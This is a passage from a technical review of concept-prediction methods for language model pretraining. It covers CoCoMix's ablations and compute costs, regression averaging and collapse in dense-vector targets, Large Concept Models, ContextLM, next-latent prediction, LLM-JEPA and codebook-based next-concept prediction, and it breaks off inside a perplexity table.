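With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the best possible student's predictions are a mixture of about 91% the true probabilities and 9% GPT-2's. If "rates" has a true probability of 0.8 and GPT-2 gives it 0.3, the best student gives it 0.75. GPT-2's influence helps early in training, when its predictions are far better than the student's, but hurts once the student is better than GPT-2.

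CoCoMix doesn't have this problem, because the concept loss applies to an intermediate layer and leaves the best output distribution unchanged. Predicting a useless concept takes up some capacity in the lower layers, but the upper layers can learn to ignore it.

However, the distillation baseline is easy to improve. A developer could reduce $\lambda$ to zero once the student catches up, and keep the early benefit without the later harm. Tack and colleagues keep it at 0.1, so their results show that CoCoMix beats distillation with a fixed weight. This is weaker evidence for CoCoMix than beating distillation that stops at the right time would be.

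In the OpenWebMath experiment, the new models train on mathematical web pages, whereas GPT-2 and its sparse autoencoder (SAE) learned from general ones. CoCoMix still performs best, and distillation does clearly worse than NTP. GPT-2's features evidently remain useful on text that differs from the text they were learned from. The shift is moderate, though, because OpenWebMath is still web text and much of it is ordinary prose around the formulas.

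### What each ablation isolates

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. Tack and colleagues ran their ablations on the 69-million-parameter model, trained on 20 billion tokens. They present most of the results as training curves, which show the ranking of the variants more clearly than the size of the differences.

Selecting labels by attribution score made training 17.5% more token-efficient than selecting the most active features. This figure compares two versions of CoCoMix, so it is not part of the 21.5% saving over NTP. Tack and colleagues conclude that attribution finds the more important concepts. But attribution labels, unlike activations, also depend on the actual next token, and that information might help even if the features were meaningless. To check this, one could sort the vocabulary into arbitrary groups and train the same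 intermediate layer to predict the next token's group. If that worked equally well, the SAE would be unnecessary for efficiency. None of the ablations includes this control.

**SAE features versus whole hidden states.** Another variant drops the SAE and uses a small two-layer network to predict GPT-2's entire hidden state. The model compresses and inserts that prediction as before. Tack and colleagues measured the prediction error by absolute, squared and cosine distance, and all three gave worse perplexity than CoCoMix. They suspect that a full hidden state includes a lot of noise that the SAE filters out. But unlike CoCoMix's usual target, this variant's target also contains no information about the actual next token, so the fair comparison would be with CoCoMix using activation labels, which lack that information too.

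Training with the concept loss but no inserted vector improved perplexity modestly. Inserting the vector without the concept loss gave the model the same additional parameters and positions as the full method, but nothing tied them to GPT-2's features, and this made little difference. This suggests that longer sequences alone don't explain the improvement. Most of the gain required both the concept loss and the inserted vector.

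Adding the concept vector to the hidden state also outperformed next-token prediction, though by less than interleaving did, and it avoids nearly all of the extra computation that interleaving requires.

**Pause tokens.** A pause token is a learned vector with no content of its own that gives the model an extra position to compute with. Tack and colleagues inserted one after every token, at the layer where CoCoMix inserts its concepts. CoCoMix did better than pause tokens, whether or not they were combined with distillation. An online summary of the conference version by Tack and colleagues gives perplexities of 25.1 for pause tokens and 24.7 for CoCoMix. With NTP at 25.3, the extra positions would provide about a third of CoCoMix's gain and the concepts the rest. The preprint's abstract lists pause tokens among the methods that CoCoMix outperforms, but the conference abstract mentions only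 NTP and distillation.

Some uses of extra computation are more effective than adding a blank position. *PonderLM* (Zeng, 2026) reports large gains from running Pythia models more than once per token before each prediction. A 2.8-billion-parameter version did better than the ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on nine tests. This method has no concept targets, so a demanding test of CoCoMix would also compare it with repeated processing at equal compute.

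### Computation per token

Tack and colleagues acknowledge that CoCoMix uses more FLOPs than NTP. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all the work of training. The estimates below of how many more CoCoMix uses are calculated from the models' layer counts and widths, and are not results from the preprint.

In the largest model, the first 6 of 24 layers process one vector per token and the other 18 process two. Compared with a model of the same width, the work done in the layers rises by a factor of

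$$\frac{6+2\times 18}{24}=1.75$$

The baseline is slightly wider, and the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width. With widths of 2,028 for CoCoMix and 2,096 for the baseline, the factor drops to 1.64. The 2,028 is probably a misprint for 2,048, because it doesn't divide evenly among the model's 16 attention heads and gives too few parameters. With 2,048, the factor is 1.67.

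A fuller count includes the output layer and the concept head. A standard transformer layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition whenever a vector passes through. If $L_1$ layers come before the insertion and $L_2$ after it, the forward pass for one token takes about

$$F_{\text{CoCoMix}}=2\,\big[12d^2(L_1+2L_2)+dV+dC\big] \qquad F_{\text{NTP}}=2\,\big[12d^2(L_1+L_2)+dV\big]$$

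The FLOPs calculation uses a vocabulary size $V$ of 50,257 tokens, a feature count $C$ of 32,768, and each model's own $d$. For the smallest pair of models, it gives 161 million FLOPs for CoCoMix and 137 million for NTP, a ratio of 1.17.

According to the summary of the conference version, Tack and colleagues count $3.37\times10^{18}$ FLOPs for CoCoMix and $2.88\times10^{18}$ for NTP, for 69 million parameters and 20 billion tokens. The ratio is again 1.17. If the run had 40,000 steps of 524,288 tokens, or 21 billion in all, the formulas reproduce both totals to three digits. The published count therefore seems to cover only the forward pass through the weights. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, but including it would triple both totals and leave the ratio unchanged. Omitting attention matters more, because its compute roughly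 quadruples in the upper layers.

| Size | CoCoMix FLOPs per token, relative to NTP | Same, including attention | Token saving needed to break even |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 69M | 1.17 | 1.23 | 14–19% |
| 386M | 1.59 | 1.69 | 37–41% |
| 1.38B | 1.67 | 1.72 | 40–42% |

The smallest model has the lowest ratio for two reasons. It inserts concepts halfway through its layers instead of a quarter of the way, and its baseline is 22% wider, with almost 50% more weights in every layer. The extra width makes up for CoCoMix's concept head, which holds a quarter of the model's parameters.

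At 1.38 billion parameters, CoCoMix reached the baseline's perplexity with 21.5% fewer tokens, but each token took 1.67 to 1.72 times as much compute, so total compute was about 31% to 35% higher. A learning-rate schedule planned for a shorter run would reduce the extra compute, but the token saving would have to almost double to eliminate it.

The summary concludes instead that CoCoMix uses less total compute, because it needs 141 billion tokens to match the final perplexity of NTP after 200 billion. The summary doesn't identify the model, and the figure needs confirming in the conference paper. If the figure is for the 69-million-parameter model, whose FLOPs are listed beside it, the conclusion is right, and CoCoMix needs about 13% to 18% less compute than NTP. If it is for the largest model, it conflicts with the 157 billion in the preprint, and CoCoMix would still need at least 17% more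 compute than NTP.

### The cost of the labels

None of these totals includes the compute that GPT-2 and the SAE use to produce the labels. A forward pass through GPT-2 takes about 250 million FLOPs per token. The SAE's encoder adds 50 million, and the backward pass from the loss to the feature scores adds about 210 million. Together, these steps take around 0.5 billion FLOPs per token, even with the more efficient method that processes all the positions of a passage together.

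For the largest model, producing the labels takes only about 6% as much compute as training the baseline. For the smallest, it takes more compute than training the baseline, which uses about 0.4 billion FLOPs per token. This cancels any saving at that size unless the developer stores and reuses the labels. A run that repeats its text twenty times can reuse them, as long as it divides the text into the same passages each time. Distillation requires a similar amount of extra compute because it also needs GPT-2's forward pass.

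### Cheaper ways to get the same gain

Training a larger ordinary model also lowers perplexity, and whether it takes less compute than CoCoMix depends heavily on which text a developer cares about. The 20-billion-token results allow a rough comparison. The 386-million-parameter CoCoMix model takes 1.6 times the compute of the ordinary baseline of the same size, and has a perplexity of 15.9 on OpenWebText and 19.3 on LAMBADA. Interpolating between the two larger baselines, an ordinary model would need about 490 million parameters to match CoCoMix on OpenWebText, which would take around 1.3 times the compute of the 386-million-parameter baseline. To match it on LAMBADA, an ordinary model would need about 900 million parameters and more than twice that baseline's compute.

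The version that adds the concept vector to the hidden state may use compute more efficiently. The formula above, without the doubling, gives 135 million FLOPs per token for the smallest model, slightly less than the baseline's 137 million. This version also beat NTP, which is the best evidence that concept targets help at equal training compute, not counting the compute needed to produce the labels. Tack and colleagues tested this version only at this size, and preferred interleaving because their main measure was perplexity for a given number of tokens.

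With interleaving, every token the largest model generates also takes about 1.7 times as much compute as in the baseline. Interleaving could suit a developer with plenty of processors but little training text. For a model with many users, the extra compute for generation could soon exceed any compute saved in training.

### Replication and scale

The code for CoCoMix is public, but there appears to be no independent replication of the 200-billion-token runs. Most later work on concept prediction instead uses concepts that the model learns for itself. Liu and colleagues also train GPT-2 models on OpenWebText and include a baseline with added layers to match their parameter count, but their main comparisons leave out CoCoMix. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* describes a training run of 5.73 trillion tokens, almost 29 times as many as the longest CoCoMix run, and includes separate controls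 for parameters and compute.

GPT-2 is also a weak concept model by current standards. A developer could use a newer one, which might supply better labels, but labelling takes little compute for the 1.38-billion-parameter model only because GPT-2 is so small. Extracting attribution labels takes more than half as much compute per token as training the concept model did, so a concept model as large as the model being trained would add more than half the compute of an ordinary training run.

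## Predicting dense vectors alongside or instead of tokens

CoCoMix uses a sparse autoencoder to turn GPT-2's hidden states into a list of features, which serve as prediction targets. A simpler option is to skip the autoencoder and train the model to predict a whole vector. Such a vector is dense, meaning nearly all its entries are nonzero, and no entry has a separate meaning. Tack and colleagues tried this with GPT-2's hidden states, and it worked less well than predicting features. Other groups have had more success with dense targets, partly because they chose targets that are easier to predict or used the predictions differently.

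### Why regression predicts an average

The usual loss for a dense target $v$ is its squared distance from the predicted vector $\hat{v}$. If the same context $x$ can lead to several targets, the expected loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{v}-v\rVert_2^2 = \lVert \hat{v}-\mu\rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v-\mu\rVert_2^2, \qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[v \mid x]$$

The prediction affects only the first part, which is zero when $\hat{v}$ equals the average target $\mu$. The best prediction is therefore the average, even if no real target is near it.

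Suppose a story reads "The jury returned after two days", and the next sentence is equally likely to report a conviction, with the vector (4, 0), or an acquittal, with the vector (0, 4). Predicting (4, 0) gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 32 the other half, or 16 on average. Predicting (2, 2) gives 8 every time, so the model learns to predict (2, 2). But that might be the vector of an unrelated sentence, or of no sentence at all. If the chance of a conviction rises to 75%, the best prediction moves to (3, 1), which still matches neither verdict. A larger model or more data wouldn't help, because the average minimizes the expected squared error. A softmax over the two verdicts avoids this by giving each one its own probability.

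The harm depends on how the prediction is used. An average is a poor starting point for writing the next sentence, but it can still be a useful training signal for the layers below, because a hidden state must contain information about the odds to produce (3, 1) in one case and (2, 2) in another.

### Targets that move or collapse

The other difficulty arises when the model being trained also produces the target. If a small predictor $g$ has to match the model's own next hidden state, the loss is $\lVert g(h_t)-h_{t+1}\rVert_2^2$. This loss falls to zero if every hidden state is the same vector and $g$ always outputs that vector, a failure called collapse. Collapse can also be partial, since shrinking all hidden states and predictions to a tenth of their size divides the loss by 100 without making the predictions more informative.

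The standard remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the target as a constant when computing gradients. For example, if the prediction is 1 and the target is 3, the squared-error loss is 4, and its gradient is −4 for the prediction and +4 for the target. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training moves the prediction up to 1.4 and the target down to 2.6. With a stop-gradient, only the prediction moves. However, the target still changes during training because the same weights produce it, and the collapsed solution still has zero loss. Keeping the token loss protects better against collapse, because a model with identical hidden states everywhere would also predict the same next token everywhere, which the token loss penalizes.

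Another remedy is to take the targets from an already trained encoder whose weights stay fixed, as CoCoMix does with GPT-2, so that the targets can't shift or collapse during training. Neither remedy stops the model from predicting an average of several plausible targets.

### Large Concept Models

In *Large Concept Models*, the best-known attempt to replace tokens with vectors, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) at Meta trained transformers to predict the next sentence instead of the next token. An existing encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into one vector, which they call a concept although it has no named parts. The transformer learns to predict the next vector from the previous ones, without a token loss, and SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into text. The encoder and decoder stay frozen. SONAR covers 200 written languages, so the decoder can write the same predicted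 vector in any of them. A sentence averages 10 to 20 tokens, so the sequences are at least ten times shorter than those of an ordinary language model.

Barrault and colleagues compared several versions with about 1.6 billion parameters each, trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The table shows measures other than perplexity, because perplexity requires token probabilities, which these models don't give. The first three columns of results cover short everyday stories from the ROC-stories collection, and the last covers stories the models wrote after further training on instructions.

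| Version | Distance from the true next vector | Same, after decoding and re-encoding | Link to preceding text | Story coherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain regression | 0.177 | 0.237 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Diffusion, one network | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Diffusion, two networks | 0.233 | 0.231 | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| Quantised, continuous targets | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Quantised, discrete targets | 0.240 | 0.246 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

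The link to preceding text is how much the ten sentences before a generated sentence raise GPT-2's per-token log-probability for it. Plain regression comes closest to the true vector, as expected, because it is trained to minimize that distance. It loses this lead once the decoder turns its vector into a sentence and the encoder turns that sentence back into a vector. Its sentences also have almost no link to the preceding text. Barrault and colleagues suggest that the regression model outputs an average of plausible next sentences, which may not correspond to any real sentence, and the results fit this explanation well.

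Diffusion, a method from image generation, avoids the average by drawing one possibility at random. It starts with a vector of pure noise and removes the noise in steps, 40 in these experiments. Each step still uses squared error, but the model also receives a noisy version of the answer. In the jury example, the best guess is still (2, 2) when the noise is very strong. Suppose the noise later has a standard deviation of 1 in each entry and the noisy vector is (3, 1). Its squared distance is 2 from the conviction vector and 18 from the acquittal vector. This makes the conviction $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as likely, so the average weighted by likelihood is almost exactly (4, 0). The quantised versions also choose among separate possibilities, by building up the vector from codebook entries.

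An ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter token model trained on the same text did slightly better than all the sentence-predicting models, with a coherence score of 0.98. At this size, predicting sentences did not improve the writing. Barrault and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter version on about 2.7 trillion tokens. They report that, on summarization and on expanding summaries into longer texts, it generalized to many languages better than existing models of the same size.

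Qiu and colleagues later extended the design to images and video in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, adding both to the SONAR space and keeping the diffusion objective. Their model matched leading systems at captioning and question answering, and outperformed them in 61 of the 62 languages tested. For general language modelling, however, several newer methods keep the token loss and predict a vector as well.

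### Multi-token prediction as a comparison

Looking further ahead doesn't require vectors. In multi-token prediction, the model has extra output heads, each of which predicts a token at a fixed distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTP}} = -\sum_t \sum_{k=1}^{\tau} \log p_\theta(x^{t+k}\mid x^{\le t})$$

The heads predict their tokens separately, which causes a problem similar to averaging. If a flight is equally likely to land in "New York" or "Los Angeles", one head gives 50% each to "New" and "Los", and the next gives 50% each to "York" and "Angeles". Each head's probabilities are right for its own position, but drawing from the two heads independently produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

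Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens but, like next-token prediction, sets no target for the model's representations. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-3 and other large models use versions of it. The benefits vary by task. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of text. On multiple-choice tests, predicting two tokens made no difference to accuracy, and predicting four slightly reduced it.

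### Letting the token loss train the vector

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings*, avoid both collapse and averaging by giving their predicted vector no target. Their model, ContextLM, divides the text into groups of four tokens and averages the token vectors in each group. A two-layer transformer reads the averages so far and predicts a vector for the next group. The model adds that vector to the hidden states it uses to predict the group's tokens. Dai and colleagues call this next-context prediction, but they train the model only on the ordinary token loss, so no loss term compares the predicted vector with the next group's actual average.

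The predicted vector $\hat{c}_k$ learns from all the tokens in its group $J_k$ at once, through the summed gradient

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat{c}_k}=\sum_{j\in J_k}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial \hat{c}_k}$$

where $z_j$ stands for the logits at position $j$. It therefore tends to carry information that is useful for the whole group. If two continuations are equally likely, any vector will do that the later layers can turn into a 50–50 split.

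Unlike CoCoMix's interleaving, ContextLM's method adds positions only in the small predictor, one for every four tokens. Dai and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. ContextLM could match the baseline's perplexity with 39% fewer parameters, 23% fewer training tokens or 20% fewer FLOPs. At the largest size, its perplexity was 14.60, compared with 15.25 for plain GPT-2 and 15.14 for a GPT-2 with two ordinary layers added to match the parameter count.

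The benefit was much smaller in larger models with more training. On 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed text collection, ContextLM reduced the perplexity of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model from 18.27 to 14.96 (a drop in loss of 0.20), but that of the 1.4-billion-parameter model only from 7.26 to 7.16 (a drop of 0.014). Some of the gain at the smallest size may come from extra capacity, because two more layers enlarge a 6-layer model proportionally more than a 24-layer one, and the Pythia comparison has no baseline with added layers.

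### Leaving less to guess

Averaging matters less if the model receives information that settles most of the target. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a small network $g$ during pretraining to predict the transformer's next final-layer hidden state from the current one and the actual next token:

$$\hat{h}_{t+1}=g(h_t,\,x^{t+1}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{next-h}}=\text{SmoothL1}\big(\text{sg}[h_{t+1}],\,\hat{h}_{t+1}\big)$$

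The smooth L1 loss grows with the square of small errors but in proportion to large ones, and sg marks the stop-gradient. Teoh and colleagues point out that the token loss already guards against collapse, but they got better results with the stop-gradient. They also apply $g$ repeatedly to predict several states ahead, and add a loss that penalizes differences between the next-token probabilities given by the predicted and actual states.

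Because the transformer is deterministic, the text up to and including the next token determines the next hidden state. Once $g$ has that token, the only uncertainty left is about earlier text that $h_t$ does not retain. Suppose two stories have the same $h_t$, although Anna has the key in one and Maria in the other. If the next token is also the same but the next hidden states differ, $g$ can only predict a blend. Training can reduce this error by making $h_t$ record who has the key.

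Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model predicts both tokens and hidden states perfectly, $h_t$ is a belief state, meaning it contains everything in the text so far that matters for predicting the rest. The output layer gives the next token's probabilities from $h_t$, and $g$ gives the next hidden state for any chosen token, so repeating these steps gives the probability of any continuation without going back to the earlier text. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because attention lets later positions look up earlier tokens directly. Real models can only approximate a belief state, since a single vector would need to hold a whole page if the text later repeated that page word for word.

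The method improved on next-token prediction in tests of planning, reasoning and language modelling. The trained transformer can run without $g$, but keeping $g$ can make generation up to 3.3 times faster, because $g$ drafts several tokens with little compute and the transformer checks them together.

Paired texts offer another way to make the target more certain. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025) adapts the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a computer vision approach that predicts the representation of one view of something from another view. For language, the two views might be a description and the code that implements it. The model is trained both to predict tokens and to reduce the distance between one view's embedding and the embedding predicted from the other. More than one piece of code can match the same description. For example, "lines that start with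 a digit" could correspond to the regular expression `^[0-9].*` or `^\d.*`. The best prediction is again an average, but the two vectors being averaged ought to be close together.

The reported gains are mainly in fine-tuning, where an already trained model is trained further for particular tasks. According to the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), LLM-JEPA improved on ordinary fine-tuning for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The tasks included writing regular expressions (NL-RX), writing database queries (Spider) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The main limitation, according to the survey, is that the method needs naturally paired data, and most pretraining text has no such pairs.

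Follow-up work addresses this and other weaknesses. *DLLM-JEPA*, designed for language models that fill in hidden tokens, makes both views from a single text by hiding different parts of it. It needs 33% less compute for JEPA training than LLM-JEPA, and improves GSM8K accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over fine-tuning without a JEPA loss. In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) argue that closely aligned views don't guarantee accurate predictions. They get better results than LLM-JEPA by also training on stored examples from earlier steps.

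### Predicting a summary of future text

In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) use one extra head to predict a summary of the text from position $t+2$ onwards. They first train a reverse language model, which predicts each token from the text after it. Its hidden state tends to keep the parts of the later text that are relevant to the next token. The forward model then learns to match that state, with squared error added to the token loss. The reverse model stays fixed during this step, so the target can't collapse. The head's predictions are averages over possible futures, but the model doesn't use them to generate text.

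A simpler version predicts which tokens occur in a window of future text, but not their order. It makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for every token in the vocabulary, so its target isn't a dense vector.

A graph puzzle shows why such targets might help. Two paths lead away from a start node, and the model must write out the one that reaches a given end node. In ordinary training, the model is given each correct node before predicting the next, so it can look up the next connection. Only the first node requires planning, and training provides little signal for it. Models trained to predict one token or a few tokens ahead failed on new graphs, whereas models that predicted the list of remaining nodes solved them all. In another synthetic task, where much of the future text was irrelevant, predicting the list no longer beat next-token prediction, but predicting the learned summary still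 did.

The main experiment pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent. A mathematics or code problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

| Test | NTP | Multi-token | Token list | Learned summary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
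| GSM8K (mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 50.8 | 54.1 |

The learned summary beats next-token prediction on five of the six tests, though its lead on MATH is within the margin of error. Mahajan and colleagues report standard errors over three seeds, but these are zero on both ARC tests, which suggests that the seeds varied only the evaluation, so a second training run could give different results. Among 3-billion-parameter models trained on 250 billion tokens, DeepSeek's variant of multi-token prediction scored highest on four of the six tests, but two of the four were the ARC tests, where every model scored close to chance.

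The reverse model is as large as the forward model and trains for as many steps, so total compute roughly doubles. Mahajan and colleagues consider this reasonable when text is scarcer than compute, but they do not compare their method with an ordinary model that has twice the compute. The token list needs no second model and improves on next-token prediction by an average of 1.1 points across the six tests, compared with 2.7 for the learned summary.

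### Reading and editing a dense vector

Squared error doesn't favor storing one concept per entry. Applying the same rotation $R$ to every prediction and target leaves the loss unchanged, because $\lVert R\hat{v}-Rv\rVert=\lVert\hat{v}-v\rVert$. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the two verdicts from (4, 0) and (0, 4) into roughly (2.8, 2.8) and (−2.8, 2.8). In the original vectors, the first entry is nonzero only for a conviction. After the rotation, both verdicts affect both entries, but the vectors contain the same information. Smooth L1 isn't exactly invariant to rotation, but it doesn't assign concepts to particular entries either.

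People can examine dense vectors with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a chosen property, such as whether a passage is about law. A probe needs labelled examples and can find only properties that someone thought to look for. Even an accurate probe shows only that the vector contains the information, which the model may not use.

Large Concept Models have the most readable predictions of these systems, since the decoder turns each predicted vector into a sentence. Barrault and colleagues expect this to help users edit long texts one sentence at a time. But the sentence doesn't separate topic from tone or show why the model predicted it, and the regression results show that a decoded sentence can differ considerably from the vector it came from. With next-latent prediction, the output layer can turn a predicted hidden state into next-token probabilities. These help in checking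 what the state implies but don't list the concepts behind it.

The token list is an exception, because each entry in its prediction stands for a known token. A developer who kept the extra head could see which words the model expects, but editing the list would not change the text, because the model doesn't use it as input. ContextLM's predicted vector does feed into every token of the next group, so editing it can change what the model writes, but a user would first have to find a direction that corresponds to the intended change.

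## Predicting concepts from a codebook the model learns itself

ContextLM predicts one vector for the next four tokens and trains it only through the token loss. Next-concept prediction also trains the vector to match the average of the model's own hidden states for those four tokens, and it requires the model to build the vector from entries in a learned codebook. Liu and colleagues introduced the method in February 2026 with ConceptLM, a family of models trained from scratch at up to 1.5 billion parameters. NCP-ArchPreview followed in September 2026, with 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion training tokens. The two projects share a lab and several researchers, so the larger one extends the smaller but isn't an independent replication.

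### From four tokens to codebook entries

Both designs split a transformer into a lower part, the token encoder, and an upper part, the token decoder. Between them sits a smaller transformer called the concept module. The encoder computes a hidden state for every token as usual, and the model then averages each group of four:

$$c_m=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}h_{4(m-1)+i}$$

The model then replaces each segment of the average with the nearest entry in that segment's own codebook, a method called product quantisation. Suppose an average is (3, 1, 0, 2) and the model cuts it into two segments. The first codebook holds (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the second holds (0, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 0). The entry nearest to (3, 1) is (4, 0), and the entry nearest to (0, 2) is (0, 3), so the quantised average is (4, 0, 0, 3). The two codebooks store six entries in total, which can be combined into nine different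 quantised averages.

Each average in NCP-ArchPreview is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the model splits into 32 segments of 128. Each segment has its own codebook of 128 entries, so the model stores 4,096 short vectors that can be combined in $128^{32}$ ways, or about $2.7\times10^{67}$. The codebooks and their prediction heads have 17 million parameters, few enough for a developer to retrain them separately for a new subject.

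This space is far larger than the model would need to record the exact wording, since NCP-ArchPreview's vocabulary of 100,278 tokens allows only about $10^{20}$ sequences of four tokens. The size of the codebook therefore doesn't force the model to merge different wordings of the same idea. Any such abstraction has to come from the hidden states that go into the average.

How abstract those states can be depends on how many layers come before the averaging. NCP-ArchPreview has 16, while the main GPT-2 versions of ConceptLM have none. Their concept module comes before the first layer, where each vector represents only a token and its position, so a "concept" is the average of four token vectors and would stay the same if the tokens were reordered.

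### Mixing entries to predict the next group

The concept module takes the averages for all the groups so far and computes a hidden state for the next group. For each segment $s$, a separate head turns this hidden state into weights $\pi$ over the $N$ entries $e$ of that segment's codebook. The predicted segment is the weighted average of the entries:

$$\hat{c}_m^{\,s}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\pi_{m,n}^{\,s}\,e_n^{\,s}$$

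In NCP-ArchPreview, a softmax produces the weights, so they are positive and add up to 1. In the example, weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on the first codebook give (2.8, 0.8), and weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 on the second give (0.3, 1.8). If the next group's true average is (3, 1, 0, 2), the squared error is 0.21. The nearest entries, (4, 0, 0, 3), give an error of 3, so a mixture can come much closer to the target than any single choice of entries.

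The model never selects one particular codebook entry when it makes a prediction, although Liu and colleagues describe the method as predicting discrete concepts. The target is the original average rather than its quantised copy. The nearest-entry match is used only to train the codebook.

A codebook limits the model's predictions to mixtures of entries. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* argues that the codebook keeps the model from producing arbitrary vectors, but a mixture can still be an average of incompatible possibilities, as in regression with dense targets. In the jury example, (2, 2) would still be the best prediction even if both verdicts' vectors were codebook entries. Training the heads to predict which entry will match, as a language model predicts the next token, would give each possibility its own probability. Neither design does this, so a weight of 0.7 on an entry doesn't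 mean a 70% chance that the entry will match.

### Shifting the prediction to avoid seeing the future

The decoder needs a predicted vector at every token, so the model repeats each vector four times and adds it to the token states. Tokens 1 to 4 form the first group, and the module can predict the vector for the second group only once the model has processed token 4. Position 4 is also where the model predicts token 5, so the second group's vector goes to positions 4 to 7, which predict tokens 5 to 8. The third group's vector goes to positions 8 to 11. Positions 1 to 3 receive zeros.

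The formula printed in the ConceptLM paper would break this rule, because it gives position 7 a vector that depends on token 8, the token that position 7 has to predict. The formula is almost certainly a misprint. The paper's text describes the correct alignment, and a real leak would have lowered perplexity far more than the modest amount that Liu and colleagues report.

Each layer of the concept module processes one vector for every four tokens, so it takes about a quarter of the computation of an ordinary layer, and its attention takes about a sixteenth of the computation of ordinary attention. The model adds the prediction to the token states instead of interleaving it, so the decoder's sequence doesn't get longer. The eight concept layers in NCP-ArchPreview take about as much computation as two ordinary layers, which adds about 6% in a 32-layer model. CoCoMix's interleaving adds roughly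 two-thirds more computation at its largest size.

### Three losses

The training objective adds two terms to the token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCP}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCP}}=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=2}^{M}\lVert\hat{c}_m-\text{sg}(c_m)\rVert_2^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}}=\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\lVert\text{sg}(c_m^{\,s})-d_m^{\,s}\rVert_2^2$$

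Here $M$ is the number of groups, $S$ the number of segments, $d_m^{\,s}$ the codebook entry nearest to segment $c_m^{\,s}$, and sg the stop-gradient. The concept loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCP}}$ moves the prediction towards the true average. The codebook loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}}$ moves the matched entries towards the averages they represent. In NCP-ArchPreview, the formulas imply that each loss trains these parts:

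| Loss | Token encoder | Concept module | Codebook entries | Token decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Next concept | only through earlier groups | yes | yes | no |
| Codebook | no | no | yes | no |

The concept loss can't change its target to make it easier to predict, but it can train the encoder to store information in earlier groups that helps predict later ones. The codebook entries receive gradients from all three losses, so the token loss can pull an entry away from the centre of a cluster of similar passages and towards whatever helps the decoder.

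In ConceptLM's formulas, the concept loss has no stop-gradient on the target, so the encoder could also reduce this loss by making its averages easier to predict. The codebook loss has a second term that pulls the hidden states towards the entries, although the paper states that this loss doesn't affect the hidden states. NCP-ArchPreview adds the stop-gradient and drops the second term.

A well-known weakness of codebooks is that only the nearest entry moves at each step, so entries that start far from all the data may never move, and a few entries end up with every match. Liu and colleagues often saw this collapse when the concept module came before the first layer. They fixed it by passing all the entries through a small shared network, so that updating one entry also moves the others. The models then used nearly 100% of the entries. This shows that the codebook works as a set of reference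 points, but not that its entries mean anything to a person.

### ConceptLM and the size of its baselines

Liu and colleagues built ConceptLM by adding a two-layer concept module to GPT-2, and trained on 8 billion tokens of OpenWebText. ConceptLM matched the largest plain GPT-2 with 76% of the training tokens, 63% of the parameters or 81% of the compute. Plain GPT-2 lacks the two additional layers, so to check how much they contribute, Liu and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2 with two more ordinary layers. All numbers below are perplexities, and the averages cover OpenWebText, WikiText and two versions of LAMBADA.

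| Size | Text | Plain GPT-2 | Two more layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 124M | OpenWebText | 22.04 | 21.22 | 20.68 | 20.56 |
| 124M | Average | 101.94 | 99.14 | 87.19 | 84.75 |
| 355M | OpenWebText | 17.97 | 17.67 | 17.03 | 16.81 |
| 355M | Average | 52.57 | 52.55 | 43.06 | 40.51 |
| 774M | OpenWebText | 16.01 | 15.89 | 15.41 | 15.20 |
| 774M | Average | 36.35 | 32.89 | 31.80 | 29.61 |
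| 1.5B | OpenWebText | 14.99 | 14.94 | 14.60 | 14.40 |
| 1.5B | Average | 29.68 | 30.01 | 25.93 | 26.38 |

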